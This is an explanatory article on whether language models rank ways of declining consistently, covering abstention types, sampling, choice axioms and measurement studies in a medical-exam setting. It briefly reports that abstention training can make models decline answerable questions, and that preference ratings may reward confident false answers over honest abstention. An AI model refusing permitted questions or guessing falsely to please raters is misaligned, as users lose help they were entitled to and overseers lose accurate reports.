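# Consistency of language models' preferences among ways of declining and asking for help

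## The different ways a model can decline

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Sometimes the best reply contains no answer, because the question is faulty, the model lacks the information, or its developer has put the topic off limits. Researchers call a reply that withholds the answer an abstention, and they have mostly studied whether models abstain when they should. A narrower question is whether a model, which can decline in several ways, favours some of them over others in a stable order.

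In an invented exam question, a healthy 24-year-old woman who is not pregnant has had burning urination for two days, with no fever or back pain. The task is to choose which drug she should get first, and the options are vancomycin, metronidazole, fluconazole and acyclovir. A usual choice would be nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic for simple bladder infections, but someone has removed it from the list. The remaining options are two antibiotics that doctors use for other infections, an antifungal and an antiviral.

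Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test this way in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked every question, and only the 68 for which "None of the other answers" was now correct went into the test set. This suggests that deleting the best option often leaves another defensible one. The bladder question avoids this problem because none of its four drugs is suitable.

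"None of the above" is a claim about the options. A user who accepts it can rule out all four drugs and look for another. Its truth doesn't depend on who makes it, and a model has grounds for it only after ruling out every drug on the list. The model may still be unable to name the right drug.

"I don't know" is a claim about the model, so it doesn't help the user rule out any of the options. If the model would write "nitrofurantoin" when asked the same question without a list, then "I don't know" is also arguably false here, while "None of the above" is true. So when an experiment deletes the correct answer and the models choose "None of the above" more readily than "I don't know", the reason could be a preference for firm wording or just accuracy.

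"I need assistance" is a request, so it isn't true or false, and it works if somebody responds. The user learns that something is missing, but not whether it is a urine culture, the patient's allergies or a doctor. This may be the most useful of the phrases in a clinic, but it is a slightly strange option to include in an exam, where nobody is there to respond.

The model can also say "I can't help with that", which is a statement about what it will do. The user learns that it won't answer, but learns nothing about the drugs. "Can't" can mean either that the model is unable to answer or that it isn't allowed to, so she may wrongly conclude that the question was too hard or that the topic is forbidden.

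*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presented 17 models with the phrases "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance" in a medical experiment. It treats the three as framings of a single act because each keeps the model from committing to a wrong answer. That is reasonable for scoring an exam, but the phrases lead to different next steps for the woman with the bladder infection.

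### Abstention, refusal and help-seeking

An abstention is any response that withholds an answer to the question asked, whatever its wording or reason. Each of the four phrases is an abstention when it stands alone. A refusal is an abstention that a model gives because it is unwilling or not permitted to comply, for instance when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. A model that declines because it lacks knowledge has abstained without refusing. Help-seeking means asking a person or another system for information, clarification or assistance. It overlaps with abstention, but a model can also seek help while answering, as when it asks for a urine culture and still names a likely drug.

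The idea of a machine that abstains is older than chatbots. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical paper about classifiers (programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes), starts from a question with a finite set of full answers, such as "malignant" and "benign" for a tumour. An abstaining classifier has one more possible output, outside that set. It can decline in only one way, so it can't rank ways of declining, whereas a language model can decline in an open-ended number of ways. An exam can also list "None of the above" as option E, alongside the drugs, which formally makes abstaining one more answer to choose. The paper also quotes an observation that human experts will say "I don't know" and then ask another expert. A multiple-choice test separates the admission from the request, which people often make together.

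For free text, the most useful catalogue is in Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field that appeared in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2025. They take over from earlier work five types of abstention expression, meaning the words that convey an abstention. The examples here are invented, to fit the bladder question:

1. The model indicates that it cannot assist ("I can't help with that").
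2. It refutes the query ("The question assumes that one of these drugs is right, and none is").
3. It gives several perspectives without preferring one ("Some doctors would treat now, others would wait for a culture").
4. It perceives a risk and answers cautiously, with a disclaimer ("See a doctor first, but nitrofurantoin is common").
5. It offers no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge or certainty ("I don't know").

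"None of the above" fits best under refuting the query, but "I need assistance" fits none of the five types, because none of them is a request. The catalogue includes the cautious answer with a disclaimer, although such an answer withholds nothing. Wen and colleagues can include it because they treat abstention as a matter of degree, with partial abstentions in the middle, such as a reply that declines to answer and then guesses what the answer might be. They also use "refusal" broadly, defining abstention as "the refusal to answer a query", whatever the reason.

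Their formal model treats abstention as a matter of degree. For a query $x$ and a candidate response $y$, three functions return values between 0 and 1: $a(x)$ for how answerable the query is, $c(x,y)$ for the model's confidence in the response, and $h$ for how well the query and the response fit human values. If any value is 0, the system abstains fully, $r(x,y)=1$. If all are 1, it answers, $r(x,y)=0$. Otherwise, a function $M$ that the system's designer picks combines the values into a partial abstention.

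The three functions correspond fairly well to three of the phrases. Low answerability is a reason for "None of the above", low confidence for "I don't know", and a conflict with human values for "I can't help with that". But the output $r$ is an amount, which doesn't indicate which phrase to use. When a question is badly posed and risky, and the model is also unsure of the facts, the framework has the model abstain but leaves the choice of phrase open. If models have an order of preference among the phrases, it would show up in that choice.

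### How a model produces one response rather than another

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities through the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the user or the developer picks. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and as $T$ approaches 0 the program simply takes the leader every time.

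Suppose an exam question has four options and the model must reply with one letter. At $T=1$, the model gives probability 0.40 to one wrong drug, 0.35 to "None of the above", and 0.15 and 0.10 to two other wrong drugs. At $T=0.7$, the setting Guo and colleagues used, these probabilities become about 0.45, 0.37, 0.11 and 0.06. At $T=0$, the model always picks the first wrong drug. The same network therefore abstains on this question 35%, 37% or 0% of the time, depending on the temperature. A model that abstains on one run and guesses on the next has not necessarily contradicted itself, because both answers can be drawn from the same fixed probabilities. Measuring its tendency to abstain requires the rates over many runs.

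When the options are in a lettered list, the model outputs "D" and not the phrase next to it, so any preference for a letter or a position in the list gets mixed up with the preference for the phrase. In free text, "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "That's unclear to me" split the probability of abstaining, so the rate of any one phrase understates the rate of abstention. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering adds more variation, because the probabilities for the final letter then depend on that reasoning.

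The scores come from training. Pretraining adjusts the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. At that stage the model continues documents, so given an exam question, it may well produce another one. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so that it follows requests and responds as an assistant. Developers often add preference training, in which people (or a model that stands in for them) compare responses, and training makes responses like the preferred ones more probable.

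Developers deliberately teach abstention in these later stages, and they tend to do it by training models on specific phrases. In work surveyed by Wen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and trained the model on the result. Varshney and colleagues paired unsafe prompts with fixed refusals that led into a safe reply. This training works, but it can also make models decline questions they could have answered.

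Researchers disagree about whether models that learn to decline carry the skill over to new subjects. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on data that included refusals (a method they call R-tuning), argue that the skill is independent of the task, but Feng and colleagues found that it generalises poorly across domains and models. Wen and colleagues add, in the 2024 preprint of the survey, that the training sets tend to stick to a few formats of question and response, and they suggest using more varied abstention expressions. If Feng and colleagues are right, there is little reason to expect that a model trained to write "I don't know" will treat "I need assistance" as a similar response.

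A preference here is a measurable tendency to choose one response over another, and the word doesn't imply feelings or desires. If a model is offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know" on 1,000 questions, and picks "None of the above" 300 times and "I don't know" 50 times, it prefers "None of the above" on those questions, with that prompt and at that temperature. The "preferences" in preference training are those of the people who compare the responses. Whether many of a model's preferences form an order is a separate question with its own formal conditions.

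### What the choice of words does to users

If a model picks among these phrases for reasons unrelated to their meaning, the user gets a misleading hint about what to do next. The wording also matters to developers, because an abstention rate measured with "None of the above" as an option may not hold in a product that offers a button marked "Ask a nurse".

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested people's reactions directly in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 participants in the United States 18 general-knowledge questions each, with AI responses. Some responses were correct, and others were hallucinations, plausible but false answers that the researchers had prepared in advance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In four of the five experimental conditions, two or four of the 18 responses were abstentions, with nearly fixed wording: "I'm unable to answer that question."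 In half of those conditions, the abstentions included a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. The study calls these responses refusals, but they are abstentions in the wider sense because the reason given is a lack of knowledge. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each response.

| Condition | Correct answer | Hallucination | Abstention |
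|---|---|---|---|
| Two abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two abstentions, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four abstentions, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four abstentions, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People were happier with a false answer than with none, even though they partly recognized that the false answers were less accurate. On a separate five-point accuracy scale, they rated the hallucinations about 3.1 and the correct answers about 3.9.

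Adding a reason raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when abstentions were rare. When there were four abstentions, the gain was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons participants read. The presence and frequency of abstentions also did not change how participants rated the system as a whole, although those with a strong need for definite answers gave higher ratings to a system that never abstained.

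Part of the effect's size is probably an artefact. The item read "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?", and an abstention has no answer to be satisfied with. The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and the replies had no consequences for them; a patient choosing a drug might feel differently about a confident falsehood. Nahar and colleagues deliberately kept the wording almost constant, so their data cannot show whether people would take "I need assistance" better than "I don't know". The data do show that a short explanation can matter a good deal to the reader, at least when abstentions are rare. Similarly, in earlier work covered by their review, Wester and colleagues found that bare denials frustrated users more than replies that informed or redirected them.

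Ratings like these can also influence models through preference training. Nahar and colleagues warn that such training could reward a guess over an honest abstention. It could plausibly also affect how a model abstains. Raters who dislike a bare "I'm unable to answer" but mind it less when a reason is given would push a model towards the phrases they prefer, whether or not those phrases are true of the question at hand.

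## What a consistent order of preference would require

Guo and colleagues found no settled order among "None of the above" (N), "I don't know" (K) and "I need assistance" (H) in their medical experiment. A settled order requires more than a preference within each pair of phrases. A model might pick N over K, K over H, and H over N, in which case nobody could rank the three from best to worst. Economists and psychologists have worked out the conditions that choices must meet to fit a ranking, mostly by studying people who choose among gambles or goods, and researchers now apply the same conditions to language models.

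### Conditions on the choices

An order must cover every pair of options, which economists call completeness. When the menu holds only N and K, the model must pick one more often or pick both equally often. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measure completeness as the probability that the reply is one of the options on the menu. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses a stricter test, which a model fails if it replies "undecidable" or changes its choice when the two options swap places.

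Completeness is hard to apply to declining, because a model can also decline to choose between ways of declining. If the only options for the bladder infection are "I don't know" and "I need assistance", the model might reply "Neither, she needs nitrofurantoin". That is the most useful reply the model could give, but it isn't one of the options, so a failure of completeness may result from the options offered.

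Transitivity means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences are both transitive and complete, each phrase can be given a number so that the phrase with the higher number is always chosen. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that when choices are not transitive, no process that ranks the options can have produced them, however well the model justifies each one.

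If a model's preferences can form a cycle, such as N over K, K over H and H over N, a developer who knows the first two preferences still can't predict which phrase users will see when the model chooses between N and H. The traditional argument against cycles, the money pump, has little force here because nobody trades phrases with a chatbot. In that argument, someone with cyclic preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up where they started, with less money.

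Buchanan and Foster point out that transitivity holds automatically within a single prompt, because the model gives every token a score and a ranking by score can't contain a cycle. Transitivity can fail only across prompts, where the score for N on a menu with K may differ from its score on a menu with H.

Regularity requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the probability of choosing an option already there. Suppose a model chooses between "None of the above" and "I need a urine culture", and picks the culture 40% of the time. Adding a vaguer request, "I need something else", may take choices from both, but if the culture's share rises to 50%, the model has violated regularity. People do behave like this, and economists call it the attraction effect. Adding a decoy that is plainly worse than one of two options, but not plainly worse than the other, can reverse which of the two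 people choose more often. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) credits the effect to work by Huber and colleagues from 1982.

A stronger condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay fixed whatever other options are offered. This is too strict for ways of declining. Suppose a model splits evenly between N and "I don't know", and "I do not know" is added as an equally attractive option. If the ratios stay fixed, each option gets a third, so N falls from 50% to 33% only because the same admission is listed twice. A sensible chooser would leave N at 50% and divide the other half between the two spellings, though both outcomes satisfy regularity.

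Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found that a commercial decision model's behavior fell between the two outcomes. A change in the ratios among abstention phrases is therefore not by itself an inconsistency, but a rise in the probability of an existing option would be.

The choice also has to stay the same when someone reorders the options. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, state this for pairs: a model that prefers A when the question is "A or B?" must not prefer B when the question is "B or A?". They add that a ranking from best to worst must be the exact reverse of one from worst to best. Averaging over both orders doesn't fix a failure, because a model that always picks the first option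 would score 50% for each phrase, the same score that indifference would produce.

One of the three phrases, "None of the above", makes this condition hard to test. Moving it from E to A changes its meaning because no answers are above it, so avoiding it there is not an error. Bedi and colleagues used "None of the other answers", which works in any position.

Replacing a wording with a true synonym shouldn't change the choice either, but it is hard to decide what counts as a synonym. "I do not know" is a safe synonym for "I don't know", but "I'm not sure" is weaker, since people often use it when they have a decent guess. One workable standard is to treat two wordings as synonyms if they are true in the same cases and lead the user to the same next step. By that standard, "None of the above" and "None of the listed drugs" are synonyms when the option comes last. N, K and H are not synonyms,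 so a model may treat them differently as long as it does so in a stable way.

### One order for each kind of situation

None of these conditions requires the same order for every question. The best way to decline depends on why the model can't answer, and *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these reasons. It studies only questions that have a verifiable answer, where the model withholds a candidate answer because the support for it is too weak. It distinguishes these cases from refusals for safety and from questions that are unanswerable or underspecified.

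A different order is defensible in each of the following cases:

- In the bladder question, someone has deleted the right drug. N is true and useful. K comes next, and H comes last because an exam has nobody to respond. The order is N, K, H.
- A question asks for an obscure fact that the model never learned. K is the honest reply. H comes next, since somebody could look the fact up, and N comes last because the model has no grounds for ruling out the options. The order is K, H, N.
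- A question asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight. H is best, because the weight would settle the matter. N is at least a warning against picking a listed dose, whereas K wrongly suggests a gap in medical knowledge. The order is H, N, K.

Consistency then means a stable order within each kind of situation. If a test contains equal numbers of all three kinds and the model follows the right order every time, it will choose N over K, K over H, and H over N, each on two thirds of the questions. Pooling the results thus produces a cycle even though the model is perfectly consistent. Pooling can also hide disorder. When Wasson and colleagues averaged models' moral choices, they got tidy rankings that matched none of the individual sets of choices.

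Researchers who can invent a new kind of situation after every odd choice can explain away any inconsistency, so they must fix the kinds before seeing the results. They must also define them by something other than the phrase the model chose, such as whether the experimenter deleted the right answer or left out the child's weight.

### The confidence at which abstaining pays

An experiment can test two wordings separately, offering each alongside the substantive answers and comparing how often the model abstains. A short calculation determines whether those rates reveal an order of preference. It is a version of a rule for rejecting uncertain cases that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits to Chow's work from 1970.

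Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and abstaining in a given wording is worth $a$. Let $p$ be the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its best answer being correct. Answering then earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average, and the model should answer only if that exceeds $a$:

$$p - (1-p)c > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1+c) > c + a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+a}{1+c}$$

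With $c = 1$, three wordings with different values give three thresholds. The figures in the last column hold if the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions.

| Value of the wording, $a$ | Threshold | At a confidence of 0.60 | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | answer | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | answer | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | abstain | 65% |

Several published scoring rules are special cases of this formula. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model that a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. Then $c = t/(1-t)$ and $a = 0$, so the threshold is $t$. The rule in Moon's prompts gives $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for a mistake, so $a = t$ and $c = 0$, and the threshold is again $t$. In Zong and colleagues' main prompt, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and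 "I don't know" earns 0.4, so the threshold is 0.70.

Under these rules, the experimenter announces $a$. In a wording experiment, the experimenter doesn't tell the model that one phrase is worth more than another, but tries to infer any difference in value from how often the model abstains. The same threshold $t$ can result from a large penalty for mistakes or a high value for abstaining, so the abstention rate can't reveal the size of $a$ unless $c$ is known. It might still reveal which wording has the higher value, but a difference of 0.1 in $a$ moves the threshold by only $0.1/(1+c)$, which is 0.05 when $c = 1$ and 0.01 when $c = 9$. If the model treats mistakes as very bad, wordings of quite different value will produce nearly the same abstention rate.

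The inference also requires confidence to have the same distribution in every condition. The abstention rate is the share of questions on which confidence does not exceed the threshold, so it depends on both the threshold and the distribution of confidence. Suppose H is worth 0.3 and K is worth 0.1. In the K condition, the threshold is 0.55 and confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model abstains on 55% of questions. In the H condition, the threshold is higher, at 0.65, but the questions are easier and confidence is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. The model therefore abstains on only 42% of questions, and the phrase with the higher value has the lower abstention rate.

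Using the same questions throughout helps but doesn't guarantee equal confidence, because the options are part of the prompt. A list that includes "I need assistance" might make the question look harder and lower the model's confidence in every drug. The comparison can also miss a real difference in value, because all three wordings in the table produce identical rates if a model's confidence is always either below 0.4 or above 0.8.

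When the exam scores "none of the above" (N) as an answer, its value also depends on how likely it is to be correct. If the model gives probability $q$ to none of the listed options being right, choosing N earns $q - (1-q)c$ on average, where $c$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With $c = 1$ and $q = 0.65$, that is 0.3, so N beats an "I don't know" worth 0.1 on accuracy alone.

Comparing the conditions question by question is a stricter test than comparing rates. Moon applies such a check to announced thresholds. If a model's confidence stays fixed and it declines a question at one threshold, it must also decline that question at any higher threshold. Similarly, if the wording N is worth more than the wording K, a model that declines a question when offered K must also decline it when offered N. Two conditions can have plausible rates, such as 55% and 65%, and still fail this check on many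 questions.

Some of these reversals matter more than others. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) derives the loss from a wrong decision when abstaining earns 0. The same formula applies when abstaining earns a different amount, and the loss is $(1+c)$ times the distance between confidence and threshold. With $c = 1$ and a threshold of 0.55, answering at a confidence of 0.53 gives up 0.04 points, while abstaining at 0.95 gives up 0.80. A few reversals close to the threshold are therefore weak evidence against a stable order.

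The values should also predict direct choices. If N is worth 0.3 and K is worth 0.1, a model that abstains with both available should pick N. The threshold with both available is 0.65, the same as for N alone, so at a confidence of 0.60 the model answers when only K is available and abstains when N is also available. If abstention rates put N above K but the model picks K when both are available, at least one of the two measurements does not reflect a stable value.

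Actual models can be far from coherent decision-makers. In Moon's experiment, a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the announced threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a model that did respond to the threshold, but when its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 67% rather than 80%. Such a gap could mean that abstaining has some extra value to the model, or that its decisions don't depend on the confidence that was measured, and the abstention rate can't show which.

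### When choices are partly random

Language models sample their replies, so "the model prefers N to K" has to be a claim about probabilities. Write $P_{NK}$ for the probability that the model picks N when the menu is N and K. Weak stochastic transitivity applies the old condition to majorities:

$$P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ imply } \ P_{AC} \ge \tfrac12$$

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, describe weak stochastic transitivity as the exact condition for giving every option a number so that, in any pair, the option with the higher number wins at least half the time. Suppose A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires $P_{AC}$, the probability that A beats C, to be at least as large as the larger of $P_{AB}$ and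 $P_{BC}$. For example, if N beats K 70% of the time and K beats H 60% of the time, N must beat H at least 50% of the time under the weak condition and at least 70% under the strong one.

The Bradley-Terry model is stricter again. It gives each option a score $\theta$ and sets

$$P_{AB} = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so two comparisons determine the third. To predict it, multiply the odds. A 70% preference is odds of 7 to 3 and a 60% preference is odds of 3 to 2, which gives 7 to 2, so N should beat H about 78% of the time. Comparing N with H directly is enough to test the model.

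Bradley-Terry is a random utility model, in which each option gets a partly random value on every trial and the option with the highest value is chosen. Buchanan and Foster show that a language model's sampling step has exactly this form. Adding independent noise from a particular distribution to each token's score, with the temperature as the noise's scale, and then picking the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities as the usual formula. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) notes that random utility implies regularity. So if the scores stayed the same from prompt to prompt, sampling alone could not produce a majority cycle or a breach of regularity, except by chance in small samples. If either appears reliably in one-token choices, the scores have changed with the set of options offered.

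The name "random utility" covers two ideas in this literature. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use it for one fixed score per option plus independent, identically distributed noise, which implies strong stochastic transitivity and so rules out majority cycles. Wasson and colleagues test a more general version, in which the options' values may vary together in any way and majority cycles can occur. Each draw of values puts the options in some order, so this version is equivalent to picking a complete order at random on every trial and following it. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits this equivalence to Block and Marschak's work from 1960.

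### A worked cycle

Suppose a model picks N over K 70% of the time, K over H 60% of the time, and H over N 55% of the time. These majority preferences form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Given the first two rates, weak stochastic transitivity requires N to beat H at least 50% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 78%, but N beats H only 45% of the time. One fixed order with independent noise can't produce these numbers.

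A mixture of orders can. Any single order of the three phrases makes at most two of the statements "N is above K", "K is above H" and "H is above N" true, since all three together would form a circle. It also makes at least one of them true, since otherwise the circle would run the other way. Averaging over any mixture of orders therefore gives

$$1 \le P_{NK} + P_{KH} + P_{HN} \le 2$$

For three options, Wasson and colleagues note, inequalities of this kind are all that a mixture has to satisfy. Here the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.85, which is below the limit of 2. This is one mixture that works:

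| Order followed | Share of trials | Adds to N over K | Adds to K over H | Adds to H over N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, K, H | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| K, H, N | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| H, N, K | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| N, H, K | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The three most common orders are the ones that suited the questions about the deleted drug, the obscure fact and the missing weight. A test that mixed such questions could produce this cycle even if the model handled each kind consistently. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the cycle could also arise because a model trained on text by millions of people with incompatible values may follow different orders on different trials of the same question.

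A mixture of consistent orders cannot produce stronger cycles. For example, rates of 90%, 80% and 70% sum to 2.40, above the maximum of 2. A mixture can also be impossible without a cycle. Suppose the model always picks N over K and K over H, but picks N over H only 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.30 = 2.30. Every order in the mixture would have to rank N first, K second and H third, so the model would always pick N over H.

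Staying under the limit proves little, because a model that chooses at random between the options in every pair has a sum of 1.5, which is well below it. Chawla and colleagues say only that a model's choices look as if several orders had produced them, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

Temperature can change whether a mixture fits. Suppose one-token replies have probabilities of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes these to about 0.77, 0.64 and 0.57, which sum to 1.98. At 0.5, the sum is about 2.1 and no mixture fits, although the network and the prompts are the same. At 0, the sum is 3 because the model always picks the majority option. The majorities are the same at every temperature, so the cycle is always present.

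The 55% preference is the weakest in this cycle. If it comes from 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 65%, and if it is below 50%, there is no cycle. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes nearly 400 trials on that pair.

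## How the preferences are measured

Researchers can use any of five methods to measure how often a model prefers one response to another, such as choosing "None of the above" over "I don't know" 70% of the time, and a model that looks consistent under one method can look erratic under another.

| Method | Input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstention option per condition | A question, its answers and one abstention option, worded differently in each condition | A letter | Abstention rate for each wording |
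| Several on the same menu | A question, its answers and all the wordings | A letter | Each wording's share of the abstentions |
| Forced choice between two | A question and two wordings | "1" or "2" | How often, or with what probability, each wording wins |
| Phrase probability | A question and a phrase fixed in advance | A probability for every token of the phrase | The product, or an average per token |
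| Classification of free text | A question without a list | A reply, which a judge then labels | Share of replies with each label |

### One abstention option per condition

Apart from its reliance on equal confidence in every condition, this method can miss changes in which questions the model declines.

Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared several methods of finding gaps in a model's knowledge. One method adds "None of the above" to the answer options and counts a gap whenever the model picks it. They tried this on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then repeated it with the options shuffled. Mistral-7B, a small model, made the same decision to answer or abstain on about 93% of the questions, mostly because it rarely abstained. Of the questions on which it abstained at least once, it abstained both times on only 25%, which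 works out to roughly 23 of 93 questions. Inserting extra spaces into the prompt reduced consistency as much as shuffling did, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

Even a trivial change to a prompt, such as a few extra spaces, can change a model's answers. An experimenter who compares "None of the above" with "I don't know" question by question should therefore also run one of the wordings twice, with only such a change between the runs, and attribute to the wording only the differences in excess of this baseline.

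Another method in the same study is closer to help-seeking. After the model answers, the researchers ask whether it needs more information, and a "yes" counts as a gap. With shuffled options, the overlap for Mistral-7B was 47%. It fell to 2% when they added a worked example to the prompt with "No" as the reply to the follow-up question. Zhao and colleagues think the model probably copied the example.

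The methods also gave conflicting results. On a test of everyday inference, the "None of the above" option and a request for a confidence score led Mistral-7B to the same decision on only 7% of questions. The models in this study are old and mostly small. Newer ones may be more consistent, though within the Llama family a larger model was not reliably more consistent than a smaller one.

### Several abstention options on the same menu

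Listing "None of the above", "I don't know" and "I need assistance" together in one prompt removes the difference between prompts. But a trial provides evidence about preferences among the wordings only if the model abstains, and some models rarely do.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models two contradictory descriptions of an invented person, place or thing, along with the option "Can't be answered". When neither description had a source, the prompt gave no basis for choosing between them. Qwen2.5 32B gave "Can't be answered" an average probability of 59.4%, but OLMo-2 32B gave it 0.2%. At OLMo-2's rate, 10,000 questions would produce about 20 abstentions to divide among three wordings of that option.

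The effect of position is also harder to control on a long menu. Four drugs and three wordings can appear in 5,040 orders, so an experimenter has to sample the orders at random. The red bus/blue bus problem arises if the menu contains two requests for help.

### Forced choice between two

If the menu has only two wordings and no drugs, every valid reply counts. This is the most direct way to look for an order of preference, but it can make indifference look like a preference.

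In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models in two ways. They based the first ranking on the model's comparisons of the values in the abstract, two at a time, and the second on its choices between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. A rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

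When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because its weakest preferences dropped out of the ranking. When those answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. These models had mostly stopped picking sides, and the researchers built the rankings only from their remaining choices.

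If a model picks "I need assistance" over "None of the above" 55% of the time, it might have a weak preference or none. Adding the option "Either would do" helps distinguish these cases, provided the experimenter reports how often the model uses it. Mahajan and colleagues discarded the neutral answers but concluded that such measurements should model them explicitly.

### Tests of consistency on other subjects

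Researchers have used forced choice to test whether models rank sources, moral principles and outcomes consistently. A consistent ranking is more impressive when it includes more options, because chance is less likely to produce it. If a coin flip decides each pair, three options form a consistent ranking 75% of the time, since six of the eight possible results are rankings and two are cycles. The figure falls to 37.5% with four options and about 0.24% with seven.

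Schuster and colleagues tested governments, newspapers, private individuals and social media users as sources. They wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, attributed each description to an invented source, and presented every pair in both orders. They measured how much an answer's probability changed when the sources were added, which removes any preference for the answer itself. All 13 models had transitive preferences, which would be very unlikely by chance. Eleven of them ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users.

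The preferences were also transitive in every model when "Can't be answered" was one of the options, with the options presented in all six orders. However, repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. When the researchers asked a model directly which source was more credible, its answer significantly contradicted its behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking a model which way of declining it prefers could be just as misleading.

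Wasson and colleagues found far less order in models' moral choices. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles, such as fairness and loyalty. They used six sets of examples, from the most severe to the mildest, each covering all 21 pairs of principles. Each set appeared in two presentation orders, making 12 sets per model.

No model was transitive in all 12 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with majority preferences that formed an order in 10. Across the five models, 36 of the 60 sets formed an order, far more than coin flips would give. But only 8 did so with every preference at 90% or more, and only 13 fitted a mixture of orders.

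Position bias may have produced some of those orders. If an experimenter always lists A before B, B before C and A before C, a model that always picks the first option appears to rank them A, B, C. Reversing every pair gives C, B, A, and both rankings are transitive. In the moral experiment, reversing the pairs changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases, and one of Grok's rankings was almost completely reversed.

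Averaging may account for part of the difference between the two studies' results. Schuster and colleagues averaged over thousands of pairs and both presentation orders before checking for transitivity, whereas Wasson and colleagues checked each set first. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their data too, the preferences of four of the five models became transitive.

*Incoherent Values?* uses a different test, with graded options. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, forming a ladder from worst to best. One ladder runs from "a faint flicker of contentment" to the most intense happiness a person has ever felt. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they ranked them correctly 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared each step with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A better step should never win less often than a worse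 one, but the results met this condition only 59.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1%, and the base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no instruction tuning, scored 10.1%.

Some of the failures could be noise. The alligator example used 20 trials per step, and if two neighbouring steps both have a true win rate of 50%, the better one will score lower in about 44% of such experiments. The method would still suit ways of declining. A ladder could run from "I need something" through "I need more information" to "I need the child's weight", with "I don't know" as the fixed alternative. When a question omits the weight, a model with stable preferences should choose the request more often as the request becomes more useful.

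### The probability of a fixed phrase

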